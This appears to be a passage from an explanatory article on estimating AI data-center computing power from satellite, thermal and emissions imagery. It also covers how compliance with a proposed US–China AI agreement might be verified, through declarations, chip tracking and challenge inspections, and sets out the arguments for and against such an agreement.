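The fifth building would have ten times the computing power of the first while using the same amount of electricity. The last two rows are guesses, since the land for both buildings was still empty in May 2026. But the first three already show almost a threefold increase in a little over two years, or about 1.6 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the same rate for improvement in chip performance per watt, but this isn't independent confirmation because both figures come from Epoch AI. At that rate, computing that takes 100 MW today would take about 10 MW in five years.

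Assuming the wrong chip can skew the computing estimate more than misjudging the power. The power estimate for Building 3 is 79 MW. If that is correct to within a factor of 1.4, the true power is between 56 and 111 MW, and with the chips that Epoch AI assumes, the building would hold about 79,000 to 155,000 H100-equivalents. If Google had used Building 2's mix of chips, the total at 79 MW would be only 48,000. Google could also replace the chips in an old building with new ones, and the cooling towers outside might look the same.

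As the power needed per H100-equivalent falls, undisclosed sites can also hold more computing power before they become detectable. At the ratio projected for Omaha's fifth building, a site at Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW detection limit would hold about 51,000 H100-equivalents, five times as many as they assume.

In late 2024, before Epoch AI published its database, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study AI computing, raised this kind of doubt. According to Krawec's summary, they argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from an image. Krawec agrees that electro-optical images can't show the chips, but replies that analysts can still use them to verify construction and visible equipment independently and to support broad estimates of capacity.

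Epoch AI's later results answer part of the objection. Analysts can often estimate a large site's power capacity to within a factor of 1.4, which is more precise than Pilz and Heim's argument would suggest. The objection still holds for chip type, which Epoch AI gets from sales and ownership records, not from images. Its estimate of the number of chips depends on the type, so that is uncertain too. If an owner bought chips secretly or moved them between sites, the images would not correct the resulting error. The cooling model estimates the most power a site could use, whereas Pilz and Heim also asked how much it does use.

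### Signs that a site is running

A finished data center may be idle, half empty or waiting for a grid connection. In ordinary images, analysts look for complete roofs and working cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico at 0 MW because neither was visible in June 2026. Epoch AI dated the opening of the first building at the Omaha site partly from its roof, which had been complete for six months. It assumed the third building would start on June 30, 2026, because little construction work remained in mid-May. These are reasonable guesses about when a building could open, but not observations of it running.

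Thermal images record heat instead of reflected sunlight, so they could provide more direct evidence. The British company SatVu sells them at a resolution of 3.5 meters, fine enough to distinguish a group of cooling units from the building next to it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before an announcement, and which cooling units and substation equipment are active. SatVu is selling these images to investors, and the article does not say how accurately the company can convert heat into megawatts. SatVu also promises monitoring around the clock in any weather, but clouds block the infrared light its cameras record, and one satellite passes over a given place only at intervals.

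SatVu offers its image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine as its example. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, took the image before the camera failed. The satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. The image shows that heat from a large computing site is visible from orbit, but not that analysts can tell a full data center from a half-empty one.

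HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, and was operational by July, according to *HOTSAT-2*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database. In SatVu's launch statement, chief executive Anthony Baker said the satellite is designed to measure "what is operating, what's idle". SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the first images, which were of two oil refineries and a gas plant. One showed Cuba's Hermanos Díaz refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This makes the claim about early detection more plausible, but a refinery is a different kind of heat source from a data center.

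SynMax, another vendor, describes in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* a 50 MW building on the Vineland Data Center campus with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone pictures from March 2026 show the building complete, with all its rooftop cooling installed, but SynMax's thermal review classified it as "Not Operational". If that is right, an analyst using the usual method, which relies on such pictures and the reported date, would probably have credited the site with 50 MW that it was not using.

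Exhaust gases are another sign of activity at sites that generate their own power. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that covers the contiguous United States every hour, detected pollution from the gas turbines at Colossus 2. This site and Colossus belong to the same company, which is now called SpaceXAI. Colossus 2 had 69 temporary turbines by August 2026. The method works only for large sources of pollution because each TEMPO pixel covers about 9 square kilometers. It measures nitrogen oxides rather than the electricity the turbines supply, and a data center that runs entirely on grid power has no turbines to detect.

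Even a perfect reading of a site's power would not show who is using the site. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI says the arrangement at a given data center is often secret. On its Omaha page, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. The power reading also would not show what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer the public's questions with an existing one, and both use electricity and produce heat.

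A site's total computation also depends on how long its chips run and at what fraction of their peak speed. Epoch AI puts Omaha's peak at 3.93 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If the site ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days, it would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. At 10% for 30 days, it would perform about 1.0 × 10²⁶, or one-thirteenth as many. The estimate of 199,000 H100-equivalents would be the same in both cases.

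## Checking compliance with an AI agreement

No international agreement limiting AI computing power is in force, and talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with narrower matters. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders disagree sharply on broader rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain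 unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Researchers have nonetheless worked out how countries might check a limit if they ever agreed on one.

### From declaration to inspection

Most of the proposals fit the same sequence. Each party declares its large AI sites, and the others check the declarations against images and look for undeclared sites. If something looks wrong, they compare it with electricity use, chip sales and reports from insiders. Then they ask for an explanation and, if the answer doesn't satisfy them, send inspectors.

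*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Within 120 days, each party would submit a register of its AI chips with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Parties would also promise not to hide anything from each other's satellites, a rule borrowed from Cold War missile treaties.

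A party with a concern would notify the other side, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The next step would be a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until it did, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each party would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

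A satellite image can justify questioning a party about a site even when it can't prove a violation. Suppose a party declares 100 MW of IT power at a site, and analysts estimate 150 MW from the cooling equipment. If the estimate is correct to within a factor of 1.4, the true figure is between 107 and 210 MW, so even the low end exceeds the declaration. An estimate of 120 MW would mean 86 to 168 MW, which is consistent with the declared 100 MW. Even the 150 MW estimate could have an innocent explanation, such as spare cooling capacity, so it makes sense to ask the party before inspecting.

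### Counting turbines in Memphis

Something like this has already happened on a small scale at xAI's Colossus data center. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines. In spring 2025, photographs taken from a hired aircraft showed 35 turbines. xAI began to dismantle the extra ones after public complaints, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12 turbines.

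The federation calls the 35 turbines a "clear violation" and takes the later count as a sign that xAI is now complying. The photographs are strong evidence of how many turbines were there, but a count alone doesn't show whether xAI broke the rules. That legal question depends on which temporary turbines needed a permit, and perhaps on how many were running.

This was also an easy case because everyone knew where the site was, the permits gave a number, and the turbines stood outdoors. A foreign government could not count on flying an aircraft over a rival's data center, though the federation notes that a satellite image would have worked too. More importantly, chips are indoors. A treaty would be easier to check from above if it limited something visible, such as cooling units or substations, but the computing power each one supported would keep growing as chips improved.

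### How much the proposals rely on images

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten ways to detect violations. A country can use five of them without the other side's permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat from chips is hard to mask. That is plausible for large sites, but the thermal images released so far don't show how well the method would work against someone trying to hide a site.

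*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory. According to the report, physical inspections are feasible immediately if governments allow access. Chips that securely report their own location would probably need better protection against tampering before they could be used.

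*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives images an even smaller role. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features on the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images and open sources as "less robust" supplements to these layers.

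Chip tracking also has gaps. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sales records might show that chips are missing but not where they went, and images might show a suspicious building but not what is inside, so each could fill a gap in the other. If 100,000 smuggled H100s were in one place, they would draw 70 MW before cooling, and analysts would have a large site to look for. If they were split into a thousand groups of 100, they would be nearly impossible to spot in satellite images.

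### What the threshold would demand

The draft treaty would require parties to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary servers. At 700 watts each, the chips draw:

16 × 700 W = 11.2 kW

With the rest of the servers, networking and cooling, the total might be 20 to 30 kW. Public trackers often miss sites below about 100 MW, which is 3,000 to 5,000 times as much. Satellites therefore can't enforce the draft's threshold, and Scher and colleagues don't expect them to. They rate how useful each method would be for checking another country's clusters of different sizes:

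| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power of the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Not listed as useful |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Not listed as useful |

The power figures are for H100s, and the times are for chips running at half their peak speed. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results. The researchers rate supply-chain tracking and whistleblower programs as very useful at every size in the table.

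The threshold is this low because of the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the banned level, so a cheater would gain little from a cluster that small. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be far easier to check from space, but it would leave out clusters that could break the training limit in a day.

Scher and colleagues propose starting with the largest sites. Parties would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Since a few large facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, this would cover most of the computing power quickly. Finding the smallest clusters would take up to two years, even though the treaty text asks for a complete register within 120 days.

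The table will also go out of date, because newer chips need less power for the same computing and better algorithms need less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues and chips keep doing 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, the power needed will fall by a factor of 4.8 a year. A model that takes a 100 MW site to train today would need about 1 MW in three years. This is why the draft would also ban research into better training algorithms and more efficient AI chips, though that ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on buildings.

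### Small, disguised and underground sites

A party that wanted to cheat could also make its sites harder to find. It could divide the chips among many small buildings, put them in a plant that already uses a lot of power, or build underground.

Dispersal is probably the hardest of these to detect in satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training could let sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on one large run. At each site, 5,000 H100s would draw 3.5 MW, far below what public trackers usually detect. Records of who bought the chips and testimony from the people who installed them would be better evidence.

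Disguise works less well against inspectors on site than against satellite images. A data center inside an aluminum smelter might have a believable electricity supply, but an inspector inside the building would recognize the rows of servers at once. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters for this reason.

Digging out an underground site and burying its power lines takes a long time, and satellites can photograph the work. The finished site is harder to find, especially if the operator releases the heat into a large body of water, a possibility that Wasil and colleagues raise. An underground site isn't necessarily evidence of cheating. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in an interview that the United Arab Emirates may start building data centers underground to protect them from attack (Center for Humane Technology,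 *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*).

Any large secret project also needs builders, cooling technicians, suppliers and researchers, and one of them might talk. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls it unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

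### How early a warning would come

Images give the most warning when a party has to build something new. Since a large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, an analyst who noticed an undeclared one early would probably have a year or more to find out what it was.

Training takes much less time. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit, in about 12 days. If the party used an existing data center, there would be no construction to see, and the outside of the building might look the same before, during and after the run.

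The draft's dispute procedure could also be too slow. It allows five days for an explanation and one day to open the site, not counting the time needed to decide on an inspection. In those six days, the same cluster could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit. A party could skip the request for an explanation and ask for an inspection immediately, but the inspection would still need approval.

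A finished model is a file that can be copied and moved, so an inspection after training can't undo the violation. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that detection at that point provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. That requires instruments inside the data center. Satellites can warn that a country is building the capacity to break an agreement, but they are poor at detecting the violation itself.

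### The case against an agreement, and the replies

Instruments and inspectors reveal secrets as well as checking compliance, a problem that satellites mostly avoid. Daley points out that someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Images of a building reveal less, and anyone can already buy them. But they leave more doubt about compliance, which gives the other side a reason to demand access. Daley describes a loop in which states restrict access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave uncertainty, and the uncertainty leads to demands for more intrusive checks.

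How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. Similarly, supporters of an AI agreement could call a power estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 1.4 good enough to catch large violations, while opponents could treat every remaining way to cheat as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

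In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any such agreement. They argue that China wants one because it is behind and intends to cheat. American courts would enforce the rules on American companies, they say, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent enforcement in China. They also think a treaty that counts and caps weapons is unsuited to AI, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They report that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this last argument.

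The point about uses is correct, but the proposals would mainly count chips, which are physical objects. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny advanced chips to China, which also depends on knowing where chips go. They cite smuggling and Chinese organizations' use of American cloud services as evidence that a treaty would be unenforceable, but both would also weaken the policy they propose instead.

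Their argument about incentives is stronger. Verification exists because parties might cheat, so distrust alone doesn't rule out an agreement. But the other powers knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and lacked the will to respond, so better images would not have helped. Daley, who favors verification, concedes that it can't create a shared interest in restraint and that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to join.

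Egan and Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, argue that verification technology can make an agreement possible. Fist's example is the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. An X-ray scanner at a Soviet missile factory measured the diameter of missiles leaving by rail without revealing secret details of their design. Daley asks for a similar check, one that shows whether a party is complying and reveals as little else as possible. Egan adds that doubts about seismology delayed a ban on underground nuclear tests for years, yet the monitoring network that scientists eventually built detected all six North Korean tests. Daley notes that the scientific group behind the network spent two decades developing and testing it.

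There may not be that much time for AI. Fist estimates that even after a verifiable chip is designed, it would take at least two years for such chips to make up most of the world's computing power. Until then, an agreement would have to rely largely on existing technology and inspectors. According to the Center for Humane Technology interview, Fist's group calculated that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips were where they should be. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 a year, so that number is achievable. But inspectors can only sample chips that are on a list. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons program elsewhere. Images could help inspectors look for undeclared sites.

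### Who would judge the evidence

The United States and China have better satellites than the companies that sell images to the public, and the draft treaty relies mainly on the two countries' intelligence agencies. Public analysts could add evidence that others can check, as they did with China's silos. Egan illustrates the value of such evidence with a trade dispute. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China left Australian lobsters to rot at its ports, citing traces of metals. Australia's own tests found no problem, but that only set one government's word against another's. Independent experts would have been harder to dismiss. In an AI dispute, they could use commercial images to support an accusation or clear a party that was wrongly accused, if companies were still willing to sell the images.

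Under the draft, such analysts could report what they found, but only a government could request an inspection. Approval would then require consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties could agree in advance to treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would be a partial remedy. The draft has no such rule for a council member that votes against an inspection.

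If the council were deadlocked, a party could still act alone. The draft allows sabotage and even military strikes, as a last resort, against a site where there is "credible evidence" of work toward superintelligence. The council would review the action afterwards, but its ruling would also need consensus, so the country that acted could block a finding against itself. A false alarm could therefore do far more damage under this treaty than a mislabeled satellite image does today.

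Daley proposes that the parties settle as much as possible before a dispute arises. They would agree on what counts as a serious breach and test the monitoring methods together. A panel trusted by both sides would assess sensitive evidence and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. The panel would help only if both governments trusted it to protect their secrets and report its findings fairly.
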